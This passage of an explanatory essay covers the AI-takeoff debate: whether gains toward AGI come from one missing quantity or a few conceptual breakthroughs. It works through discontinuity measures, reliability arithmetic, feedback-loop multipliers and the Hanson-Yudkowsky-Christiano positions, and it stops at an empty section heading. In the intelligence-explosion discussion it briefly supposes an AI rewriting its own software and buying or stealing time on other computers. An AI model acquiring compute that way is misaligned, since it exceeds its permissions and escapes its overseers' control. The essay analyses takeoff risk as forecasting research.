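# Whether AI capability gains come from a few key quantitative factors or several conceptual breakthroughs

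## What is the disagreement about?

Researchers who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how its abilities will grow on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Some expect steady growth, while others expect at least one sudden jump and propose two different causes for it.

Two machines that do not work illustrate the difference. One is a clock that is complete except that one gear is a millimetre too small to mesh with its neighbour. The hands do not move, but gears are well understood, and a clockmaker can get the whole clock working in an hour by cutting one of the right size. The other is an electric motor in 1810, when copper wire, magnets and batteries all existed but nobody knew that an electric current exerts a force on a magnet. Better wire and stronger batteries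 would not have given anyone a motor before Hans Christian Ørsted discovered that force in 1820.

Whether AI resembles one of these, and which, matters for more than forecasting. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that a jump in progress on the way to AGI would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and more likely that the outcome depends on a single deployment.

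### What goes into an AI system

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which turn numbers that stand for an input, such as a passage of text, into numbers that stand for an output through many layers of multiplications and additions. The multipliers are the network's parameters, and they start at random values. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would shrink the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this with many more examples. A language model's basic training task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text.

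The examples are the data. Compute is the arithmetic itself, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the usual kind of language model a common rule of thumb puts training compute at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and about four to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

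A network's architecture specifies which layers it has and how numbers flow between them. Most current language models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Architecture differs from compute and data in that someone has to think of a new design, whereas a company can buy more compute, and this difference comes up throughout the debate. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because every design also includes numbers that people must choose, such as the size of the step the program takes at each correction. If that step is far too large, training fails, however good the rest of the design is.

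Researchers test what a finished system can do by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The score only approximates the system's ability. A system near the lowest or highest possible score may improve a good deal while its score hardly changes.

### Four views of what is missing

In the **missing-quantity model**, nearly everything AGI needs is in place, but one factor is too low. That factor might be compute, how reliably a system carries out each step of a long task, or one badly set component. Raising it past a threshold produces a large gain, so the last step is small compared with its effect.

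On the **few-breakthroughs model**, a small number of undiscovered ideas each account for a large part of the remaining gain. A conceptual breakthrough is a new idea about how to build or train AI systems that nobody could have reached by increasing a known input. Forum writers call this view "secret sauce", and *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki about AI safety debates, also lists the names "one algorithm" and "lumpy AI progress". The number of breakthroughs matters because the more that remain, the less each one contributes on average. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, assumes for simplicity that the remaining breakthroughs are of roughly equal size. On that assumption, the last one covers half the distance to AGI if two remain, but only one percent if a hundred remain, which hardly anyone would notice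 as a jump.

The **smooth-scaling view** is that known methods improve steadily and predictably as compute and data grow. Its supporters agree with supporters of the missing-quantity model that no major idea is missing, but unlike them, they expect a system with almost enough compute for AGI to be almost as capable as AGI.

On the **many-small-innovations view**, progress comes from many modest improvements, none of them decisive. Its best-known defender is the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, he argues that research on economic and ecological innovation shows that the vast majority of gains are small.

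People disagree about whether the remaining gains in AI capability will come from more of the known inputs or from new ideas, and about whether those gains will come in large steps or small ones. These are separate questions, so someone can consistently expect one more great idea followed by a long period of smooth scaling.

On the forum, a small last piece is called a "missing gear", a looser idea than the missing-quantity model. *Missing gear for intelligence*, another page on Rice's wiki, requires only that the final piece be small and still produce a discontinuity. The piece need not be a number and could instead be a minor design tweak, a structurally distinct part, or something to do with understanding. The most general variant, "payoff thresholds", assumes nothing about the piece, only that the system becomes useful once it passes some threshold. In the wiki's example, an AI with an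 IQ of 30 is useless for AI research, but one with an IQ of 35 suddenly helps because it can automate a particular part of the work.

The same page gives "one wrong number problem" as another name for the idea, without citing a source for it. The phrase describes the sharpest form of the claim, in which the missing piece is a single number. Researchers can test that by raising the number. If compute goes up tenfold and capability only follows its old trend, then compute was not the missing piece over that range. The claim that the missing piece is a small but unidentified part is much harder to test until someone finds the part.

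The participants also don't fit neatly into the two camps. As early as 2008, *Hard Takeoff*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described general intelligence as possibly "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added", with a leap in capability following from "a few final tweaks". Elsewhere he wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights, which sounds much more like secret sauce. *Missing gear for intelligence* compares such passages and finds his position somewhat ambiguous, which seems fair.

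### What counts as a jump

AI Impacts gives the word "discontinuity" a usable meaning. A discontinuity has occurred when one advance pushes a measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would lead one to expect, and its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. For a measure that rises in a straight line, that comes to

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{value expected from the trend}}{\text{past gain per year}}$$

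Suppose chess programs gain 10 rating points a year, and a new program scores 560 when the trend for this year is 500. The jump is 60 points, or six years of progress. The group finds a similar real example on a long-running rating list for chess programs, where a discontinuity in 2007 was worth a bit over five years. If the field had been gaining 60 points a year, the same 60-point jump would have counted for only one year, so a large improvement in a fast-moving field may not be a discontinuity. When a measure grows by a constant factor, the calculation uses logarithms. If something normally doubles every year, a value 32 times the trend value is a jump of five years, since $2^5 = 32$.

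The answer depends on the choice of measure and on where one draws the trend, which AI Impacts openly decides by judgment. The group expects the distance that one brand of scooter travels per dollar to jump around more than the same figure for scooters in general, and that figure to jump around more than the one for all transport. Discontinuities are therefore easier to find in narrower measures. The group also excludes cases where a measure rises from zero. For example, the first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which the formula counts as infinitely many years of progress, but this is uninformative. Finally, the comparison is between successive systems, so a network that improves abruptly halfway through its training doesn't break the trend if the finished network is only slightly better than its predecessor.

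A jump in level is easy to confuse with a change in rate. Imagine a benchmark on which the best system scores 0 and the field gains 10 points a year. In one scenario, a new system adds 60 points at once, and progress then continues at 10 points a year. In the other, there is no jump, but the field starts gaining 30 points a year. After three years the score is 90 in both scenarios, compared with 30 on the old trend, so someone who checks only then cannot tell which one happened. Checking earlier or later would distinguish them, since the scores are 70 and 30 after one year, and 120 and 180 after six. A single surprising result is therefore weak evidence about which of the two has happened, and the literature does not always separate them. The definition in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, for instance, combines elements of both by describing a very large and very sudden jump that comes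 from a much faster rate of improvement than the trend implied.

Fast continuous growth involves no break of either kind. Suppose a quantity doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one. The last doubling adds as much in one year as all of history before it, and it would feel like an explosion to people living through it. But each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so anyone who had plotted the earlier doublings could have predicted the last one.

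The four views are mostly about causes, and the same cause can produce different ones of these shapes. A breakthrough might raise the level of capability once, or it might make every later unit of compute add more capability, which would appear as a change in rate.

### Self-improvement

This disagreement often gets mixed up with another idea, the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. The result would be a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) opens with Good's passage.

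A feedback loop is different from a discontinuity. According to AI Impacts, each step in the loop would be only a little faster than the one before, although the outcome could look much the same to humans if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough. The loop can follow any of the shapes above. A jump in level might carry a system straight past the point where it becomes a good AI researcher, and a change in rate might bring that point forward by some years. Under smooth growth, AI would help its developers a little at first and then more and more. An accelerating curve is not by itself evidence for either the missing-quantity or the few-breakthroughs model, because AI that speeds up its own development would also produce one. Yudkowsky also distinguishes feedback loops from discontinuities. In *Hard Takeoff* he calls self-improvement the biggest reason to expect a sharp break with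 the past, but "nowhere near being the only such factor".

### How the debate developed

The argument took shape in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated each other at length on the blog Overcoming Bias; LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a rematch on stage at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues collects the exchange. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells it, each invention gives people a starting point for the next. In February 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradual side on new grounds. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds the real thing, and that the worse version will already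 transform the world. The same year AI Impacts went through eleven arguments for a discontinuity and found none of them convincing, though it called the question open. By 2020 writers on the AI Alignment Forum were separating discontinuous progress from progress that is merely fast, a distinction that much of the earlier argument had blurred. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project built that distinction into its map in 2021, with the jump and the intelligence explosion as separate questions, and summarised the public positions as it understood them:

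| | Jump around AGI without self-improvement | Intelligence explosion | Economic growth once AGI has matured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way |
| Christiano | No | Yes | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way |
| Hanson | No | No | One doubling every few weeks or months |
| Sceptic | No | No | One doubling every few years or longer |

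Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, so they disagree mainly about what comes before it. Hanson expects neither a jump nor an explosion, but he still foresees an economy that doubles within months, compared with roughly two decades today.

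## How could one missing quantity cause a sudden jump?

To defend the missing-quantity model, one has to explain why a small change in one factor would have a disproportionately large effect. The possible explanations require only simple arithmetic, and working through it makes their assumptions easier to see.

### Factors that multiply

Suppose a system's output is the product of five factors, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If four of them are 0.9 and the fifth is 0.1, the output is about 0.066. Raising one of the high factors from 0.9 to 1 brings the output to 0.073, which hardly anyone would notice. Raising the low one to 0.9 instead brings it to 0.59, nine times the original output. If the output were the average of the five factors, the same change would only raise it from 0.74 to 0.9.

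Economists call factors that need one another in this way complements. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production is based on them, and is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) uses a version in which a project succeeds with probability $\alpha^{n-k}$ when $k$ of its $n$ workers make an effort, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Each worker who slacks off therefore multiplies the chance of success by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is one half and three workers are slacking, the chance is one in eight. If those three start making an effort one at a time, it rises to a quarter, then a half, then certainty. The last of them adds as much to the chance as everyone else put together, though all three do the same thing.

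A stricter version sets output equal to the weakest factor alone, like the clock with one undersized gear. Improving any other factor then gains nothing, and improving the weakest helps only until it catches up with the second weakest. With factors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, raising the 0.1 to 0.9 raises output only to 0.5. A large jump therefore requires all the other factors to be high already. This is a demanding assumption, because somebody must have improved them while doing so brought no benefit.

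AI Impacts considers the example of a self-driving car, which needs some minimum of every driving skill before it can replace a human driver. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, the car may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could become abruptly safer when such cars become common. But the group argues that people rarely have to wait for a full replacement, because they can combine a machine's strengths with their own, as drivers already do with navigation computers. It admits that this doesn't work for every skill, since a human driver can't make use of how quickly a computer thinks if the computer drives dangerously.

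In the five-factor example, the low factor had to rise ninefold to raise the output ninefold. A much smaller change is enough when one quantity enters the product many times. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a system that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, completes the task with probability $p^{100}$. That is about 0.003% when $p$ is 0.9, 37% when $p$ is 0.99, and 90% when $p$ is 0.999. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes success on the whole task almost 14,000 times as likely.

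How sudden this looks depends on what one measures. The system succeeds half the time on tasks of about 7 steps when $p$ is 0.9, 69 steps when it is 0.99 and 693 steps when it is 0.999, so each tenfold cut in errors makes that task length roughly ten times longer. The length grows steadily as errors fall, while the score on a 100-step test stays near zero for a long while and then climbs steeply. This is one proposed explanation for abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

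The steep climb depends heavily on the assumption that every mistake is fatal. A system that errs on 10% of steps but learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of its errors has an effective reliability of 0.99 per step, so this one extra skill would raise its chance of completing a 100-step task from 0.003% to 37%. If a mistake only makes the result a bit worse, output behaves more like an average than a product, and the steep climb disappears.

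Some people expect understanding to "click" for a similar reason. Suppose a text relies on ten ideas and is useless to a reader who lacks any of them. A reader who knows half of all ideas can follow about one such text in a thousand, while a reader who knows 90% of them can follow about a third. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand this argument and was unsure whether there was anything in it. He doubted that information is so entangled, even on the internet. He also expected a general AI to improve gradually in each subject, and the minimum of many smoothly rising quantities has no jumps. Yudkowsky replied that the claim was instead that a core of abilities selected for a few narrow purposes can turn out to work on almost everything. That argument is based on human evolution, and the calculation above neither supports nor undermines it.

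A more general reply comes from economic models in which a low factor among complements attracts investment. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), investors divide capital among tasks, and the tasks that receive capital accumulate data. When the tasks are complements, capital goes disproportionately to those with little data, and in the long run the data comes into balance. When tasks can easily replace one another, capital may instead flow to those that are already productive, and some tasks can stay behind. People therefore have the strongest reason to raise a low factor when it limits what the others can contribute. However, this result is theoretical and assumes that investors know which task is lagging and that money can fix it.

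The order of the steps can also produce jumps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the share of steps an AI can do may be a misleading guide to its effect on an occupation, because the gains also depend on how those steps are arranged. If an AI can do every step of a ten-step job except the fifth, a person has to take over halfway through and then hand the work back. Once the AI learns the fifth step, it can do the job from start to finish, so that step adds more than a tenth of the total gain. The paper notes that Gans and Goldfarb (2026) also find "lumpy" automation, though they attribute it to how people reallocate their time among tasks.

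### Improvements that lead to further improvements

Another mechanism starts from a feedback loop. If one improvement leads to $k$ further improvements on average, each of those leads to $k$ more, and so on, then the total is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

as long as $k$ is less than 1. For $k = 0.5$ the total is 2, for 0.9 it is 10, and for 0.99 it is 100. Once $k$ reaches 1 there is no limit. Between 0.9 and 0.99, a ten percent rise in $k$ multiplies the total by ten, and a slightly larger rise would remove the ceiling altogether.

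*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to introduce the idea. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, at the University of Chicago. For the pile, $k$ is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. On 2 December 1942, Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off, as expected when $k$ is below 1. When he had the rod pulled out another twelve inches, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

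At that point $k$ was 1.0006. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without them, $k$ would have been 0.9946, too low for a self-sustaining reaction. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a $k$ of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times as fast as it did. So $k$ determines whether growth stops by itself, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes.

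Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He uses $k$ to sort views about what happens when an AI works on improving itself. In the "intelligence fizzle", $k$ is well below 1. The argument for this view is that many problems need exponentially more computing power for each further unit of performance, so $w$ units of work return only $\log(w)$. With base-10 logarithms, a thousand units of work return 3. Reinvesting those 3 makes 1,003 units of work, which return about 3.001, and further rounds add practically nothing. A $k$ slightly above 1 resembles the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. In this case, AI would raise the growth rate gradually. In the explosive scenario, $k$ is well above 1 and the rounds are short, because the AI can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other computers, without waiting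 for anyone to build a chip factory.

*The AI explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a similar account in which AI research improves only software and the stock of chips stays fixed. If the returns to that research exceed a certain threshold, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if they fall short, each takes longer. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and every later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. By the same formula as before, infinitely many doublings would take $12/(1-0.75) = 48$ months in total. According to the quoted account, returns would in practice worsen before then, so doublings would eventually start taking longer even in the fast case.

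*Lossy self-improvement*, on the blog Interconnects, doubts that the loop would get so far. It agrees that AI models are becoming central to their own development, but argues that the more compute and agents developers put on a problem, the more loss and repetition they get. Progress would then look more linear than exponential. In the formula, $k$ would fall as the effort grew, so a high $k$ for the first few improvements would be weak evidence of a high $k$ for later ones.

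Christiano's simpler objection is that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that a $k$ of 0.999 and a $k$ of 1.001 differ very little but produce hugely different behaviour. Both seem right, over different stretches of time. After 1,000 rounds, the total is about 630 in the lower case and about 1,700 in the higher one, less than a threefold difference. After 10,000 rounds, it is about 1,000 against 22 million. If a round of AI research took a month, 1,000 rounds would take 83 years, and nobody would notice when $k$ passed 1. If a round took an hour, 10,000 rounds would take about 14 months.

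### Thresholds in usefulness

A technology's value may jump even when the technology improves steadily. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that get a little better every year until, one year, they can reach the next island for the first time.

Usefulness can also seem to take off without any threshold when a small, fast-growing part is added to a much larger, slower-growing one. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of the total and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. The whole economy then grows by 3.1% in the first year, 4.4% in the fifth and 30% in the tenth. The AI part's growth rate never changes, but someone who looked only at total output would have little warning during the first half of the decade.

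AI Impacts argues that even a real threshold may not cause a jump in value for money, and uses guns as an example. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun would become a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500, but extra speed was otherwise only slightly useful. Manufacturers could charge a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so they would put effort into it until it cost them nearly a hundred times as much to produce. If the old gun cost 1 and was worth 1, the new one might cost 95 and be worth 100. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly change.

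AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Its one supporting case is nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. In the gun example, the argument removes the jump in value for money by allowing one in bullet speed, since manufacturers may go straight from 100 to 500 metres per second to get the payoff. This is a good reason to expect continuity in how much profit AI earns, but it is closer to a reason to expect a jump in what AI can do. A buyer who cares little about price, such as a government at war, would experience the full jump.

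AI Impacts argues that people differ widely in skill and that machines overtake them at different times on different tasks, so AI does not face a special threshold where it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. A thousand sharp thresholds at different levels add up to a fairly smooth curve. They produce a jump only if many of them lie close together, or if the economically important work requires passing all of them at once, so that the weakest factor again limits the result.

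### Why a steep curve is not enough

Each of these mechanisms describes how output responds to some input, and none of them yet says how fast anything happens. If output $y$ depends on an input $x$, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{dy}{dx} \times \frac{dx}{dt}$$

so the change per year is the steepness of the response times the speed of the input. A steep response to an input that hardly moves is still slow. Suppose the system with the 100-step task starts with errors on 10% of its steps and halves that rate every year:

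| Year | Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 73% |
| 6 | 0.16% | 86% |

The response that looked abrupt now takes about five years, and no single year adds more than 25 points. It could still technically count as a discontinuity, because a straight line through the first two scores predicts about 1.2% for year 2, and the actual 8% would be a jump of more than eleven years of progress at the earlier rate. But a graph of the error rate shows no break. The jump would appear on any graph only if something cut errors tenfold within weeks.

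When $k$ changes slowly, there is also some warning before it reaches the critical value. If $k$ rises by 0.01 a year from 0.90, the total goes from 10 to about 11, 12.5 and 14 in the first three years, reaches 100 in the ninth, and has no finite limit in the tenth. Although the total grows faster each year, 1 divided by the total falls in a straight line from 0.10 to zero, so anyone who plotted it could predict the date years ahead.

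Tom Davidson applies this kind of reasoning to AI in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. His input is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. His best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as an AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He interpolates to estimate what the tasks in between require. If effective compute grew fourfold a year, crossing the gap would take between six and seven years. If it grew a hundredfold a year, crossing would take two. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Davidson predicts about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them. Over the same gap, that implies average growth of about twentyfold a year. The post compares such progress to the face of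 Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

### Would someone have raised it already?

If one input has such a large effect, it would be surprising if developers had not already increased it. AI Impacts argues that if more computing power were a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reached any given level. The exception is when the opportunity appears suddenly, for example because a new algorithm can use hardware that the old ones could not. In that case, the jump comes from the algorithm at least as much as from the hardware.

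Compute might still be the last requirement to be met. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* suggests that whether adding it would then cause a jump or only steady gains may depend on the type of AI.

Spending can also jump suddenly. Yudkowsky has argued that a slightly weaker AI may exist without changing anything, because a company's board agrees to spend a hundred million dollars on scaling up only after a later, more exciting result. Christiano thinks that if an AI powerful enough to take over the world is worth a certain sum, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half that sum six months earlier on one that would merely transform the world. This assumes that investors can roughly predict what half the money would buy. They often can when a product is already on sale, but it is harder to see how they could when the earlier versions do nothing useful.

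Some missing quantities are not things a company can buy. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time participant in the forum debates, has argued that small design changes could matter a great deal. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes his example, the mathematician John von Neumann, who made major contributions to fields from quantum mechanics to game theory. Dai reasons that von Neumann's brain must have had much the same architecture as a typical professor's, and could not have had separate improvements to many modules. A similar gain in an AI might therefore take only a few design tweaks, and a fairly small project could find them first by being luckier or a bit more talented than everyone else.

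The more general idea is that useful designs lie close together near the human level, so a small change in design, requiring no great insight, can make a large difference to what the system can achieve. Compounding is one way this might work. If two students start with the same knowledge, and one's grows by 10% a year and the other's by 15%, the second will know almost four times as much after thirty years, even though a test in the first year would have shown little difference. Similarly, a slight change in how well an AI builds on what it has already learned could matter far more by the end of a long training run than at the start.

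Dai's inference may fail, though, because two brains with the same architecture can still differ in thousands of small settings. If von Neumann's were slightly better in most of them, engineers would have thousands of things to find instead of a few. His achievements may also exaggerate the difference in ability, since a slightly better mathematician can be the only one to prove a hard theorem. Engineers routinely try different values for the settings they know about, such as the size of the correction step in training, so they would probably correct a badly set one before long. But a bad value could survive for years if everyone regarded it as a fixed part of the design.

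### When the replies fail

The gun example depends on manufacturers knowing where the threshold is. *Missing gear for intelligence* asks in a note whether AI Impacts assumes that people can determine the threshold in advance. If gunmakers did not know about the 500-metre threshold, they would raise bullet speed only as far as the small, familiar benefits justified. Whoever happened to pass 500 would then gain a hundredfold improvement at ordinary cost, and both speed-independent measures, total value and value for money, would jump. Fermi, by contrast, had calculated that his pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and cadmium-covered rods were in place when the 57th went on. Yudkowsky remarks that if Fermi had just kept adding bricks to see what happened, students in Chicago would have been in danger. He adds that nobody understands comparably well how hard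 it is to improve a general AI.

The replies also depend on the field being large. A handful of researchers cannot spend a hundred times the usual amount to reach a known threshold, and they leave many easy improvements untried. AI as a whole attracts a lot of money and talent, which makes an obvious oversight less likely. But most of that effort goes to approaches that already work, and an unpopular approach can remain a small field within AI.

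Finally, the last part may be indivisible. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its activity on a computer. Getting 99% of the way presumably gives far less than 99% of the capability. A simulation with nearly all the right connections but one wrong rule for how signals pass between cells might produce only noise. Everyone could know exactly what was missing, and invest heavily in it, without first having a slightly worse emulation to sell. The final correction would not have helped earlier versions either, because it is useless until the rest is in place.

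Current AI systems fit this case less well. A neural network usually keeps most of its ability when someone deletes a small share of its parameters, and a smaller or less trained network usually does the same job somewhat worse. An indivisible last part is easier to imagine in the tasks people give a system than in the network itself. For example, a long task may be worthless until every step is right.

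## How could a few conceptual breakthroughs cause a sudden jump?

When a clock lacks one gear, the clockmaker knows what to cut. On the few-breakthroughs model nobody knows what to make, and capability jumps when someone works it out. The argument for such a jump has four premises:

1. General intelligence has a simple core, a method that one person could understand and that accounts for most of what a general thinker can do.
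2. Nobody has found this core yet.
3. Researchers can find it in a few steps, or even in one.
4. Each step brings a large gain as soon as someone takes it.

None of these premises follows from the others. Some mathematical proofs fit on a page but took centuries to find, so a simple core might still take many steps to find. A discovery that eventually proves very valuable might also do very little for its first ten years. Self-improvement isn't one of the premises because, if they hold, there is a jump even when humans do all the research.

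*Secret sauce for intelligence* quotes Hanson agreeing that if one or two insights could create a very general AI far more capable than earlier systems, and nobody expected this, a small team might build it and stay ahead long enough to matter. He doubts those premises, and says his dispute with Yudkowsky is about how many key insights AGI takes and how lumpy they are.

### Architecture and content

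Yudkowsky's case rests on insight, one of five sources of discontinuity he lists in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He defines an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. As an example, he imagines creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later a separate ability to add six to odd numbers. To add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 this way, they would need 10,000 facts. The method children learn at school needs only 100 single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and it works on numbers of any length. A creature that discovered this method would go from doing a handful of sums to doing practically any sum.

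Yudkowsky believes that a mind's architecture, the machinery that acquires and uses facts and skills, matters more than its content, the facts and skills themselves. If so, one change to an AI's architecture can improve its performance in every subject at once. If content matters more, an AI improves as its builders add facts and skills, and no single addition makes much difference.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe up to the first humans but have never seen an intelligence. The sceptic reasons that nearly all the evolution behind human brains also went into chimpanzee brains, so chimpanzees should be 95% as good as humans at trading ideas and will soon learn to talk. The believer cannot say exactly why this is wrong, but his guesses include compound interest on learning and a single missing gear. The dialogue is a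 good warning against assuming that similar brains must have similar powers. It is weaker support for the view that a single conceptual breakthrough made the difference, since some of the believer's guesses fit the missing-quantity model better.

Hanson had opened the debate with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He had several of the key insights decades early, but the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky was shocked that Hanson would compare a mouse to a bigger prefrontal cortex. He expected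 AI to gain mostly from "brainware rewrites", and pointed out that a human can't install an improved cortical algorithm.

Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after the two debated again that year, answered several arguments for architecture. One was that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which might suggest that a single mechanism lies behind them all. Hanson replied that the same pattern could arise if able people tend to have children together, if skill at one task helps with another, or if brains differ in some general chemical resource. He saw little reason to think that people with high IQs have an architectural feature that others lack. He also argued that humans' key advantage over chimpanzees was the ability to accumulate insights through culture, which would make most of the human lead a matter of content. But culture needs a brain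 that can absorb it, so this leaves open what changed in the brain, and whether it was one thing or many.

### One algorithm

AI Impacts calls a more general version of the argument "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, people should discover it in a few steps, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring huge progress on some measure people care about. One reason to think intelligence is simple is that evolution found it relatively quickly. Another is that the mental moves needed to play Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires.

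The size of the human genome suggests a limit on how complicated the core can be. The genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes. Everything built into a human brain at birth must fit into that, and probably into much less, because most DNA is junk and many genes have nothing to do with the brain. A person learns everything else. This limit rules out a design with billions of separately engineered pieces, but it leaves room for thousands of mechanisms. Even a short design may still be hard to find, because there are about $10^{2408}$ different files of just 1,000 bytes, too many to search.

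The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, offers more specific evidence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and it handles vision, language, movement and the invention of new sciences. Byrnes treats it as proof that a powerful, undiscovered learning algorithm exists. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers do, but a correct and complete theory would let someone write a simulation that does what the cortex does, and existing simulations do far less.

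If Byrnes is right about the cortex, that supports the claims that the core is simple and that it is still missing. However, a regular structure could contain several different algorithms. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) includes the idea that the cortex runs a single algorithm as one of its three hypotheses. Six layers with different cell types and connections might contain six ideas, or twenty, and engineers would have to work out each one.

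### How large is the last step?

If the remaining breakthroughs are equal in size, as *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes, the last of $n$ covers $1/n$ of the distance to AGI. Suppose the whole distance would take 40 years at the past rate of progress. The last breakthrough would then bring 20 years of progress at once if there were two left, but less than ten months of progress if there were fifty.

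Whether a jump of 20 years' progress counts as a discontinuity depends on the earlier trend. If past breakthroughs were just as large and also came roughly every 20 years, a straight line through them predicts the new one almost exactly, even though people living at the time would see a sudden leap after two flat decades.

The rule also depends on what "equal" means. The steps might be equal in that each idea doubles capability. If capability starts at 1, two ideas bring it to 4, and the second adds 2 of the 3 points gained. Ten ideas bring it to 1,024, and the tenth adds 512 of the 1,023 points gained. In the most extreme case, nothing works until every idea is in place, so the last idea accounts for the whole gain.

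| Ideas left | Last idea's share if all add the same amount | If each doubles capability | If none works without the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 50 | 2% | 50% | 100% |

Having many ideas left to discover rules out a large final jump only if their effects are additive. If their effects multiply, the last idea still produces a large absolute gain, though on a logarithmic graph that gain is only one of $n$ equal steps.

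In the last column, the few-breakthroughs model becomes the missing-quantity model. The fiftieth idea may be a minor one that any competent engineer could have had, and it produces the whole gain only because the other forty-nine are already in place and don't work without it. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project therefore asks whether the last step is such a "missing gear" before it counts breakthroughs, since their number doesn't matter if it is.

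Real ideas are unlikely to be equal in any sense. Suppose fifty remain, one of which covers half the distance to AGI while the others cover about 1% each. If researchers find them in random order, the large one comes last only one time in fifty. But whenever it comes, it will cause a large jump, probably followed by many small steps. Researchers may instead find the most valuable ideas first because their effects are easiest to notice, which would make the last step small. Or the most valuable ideas may still be missing because they are the hardest to think of.

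### Why a late discovery could matter more

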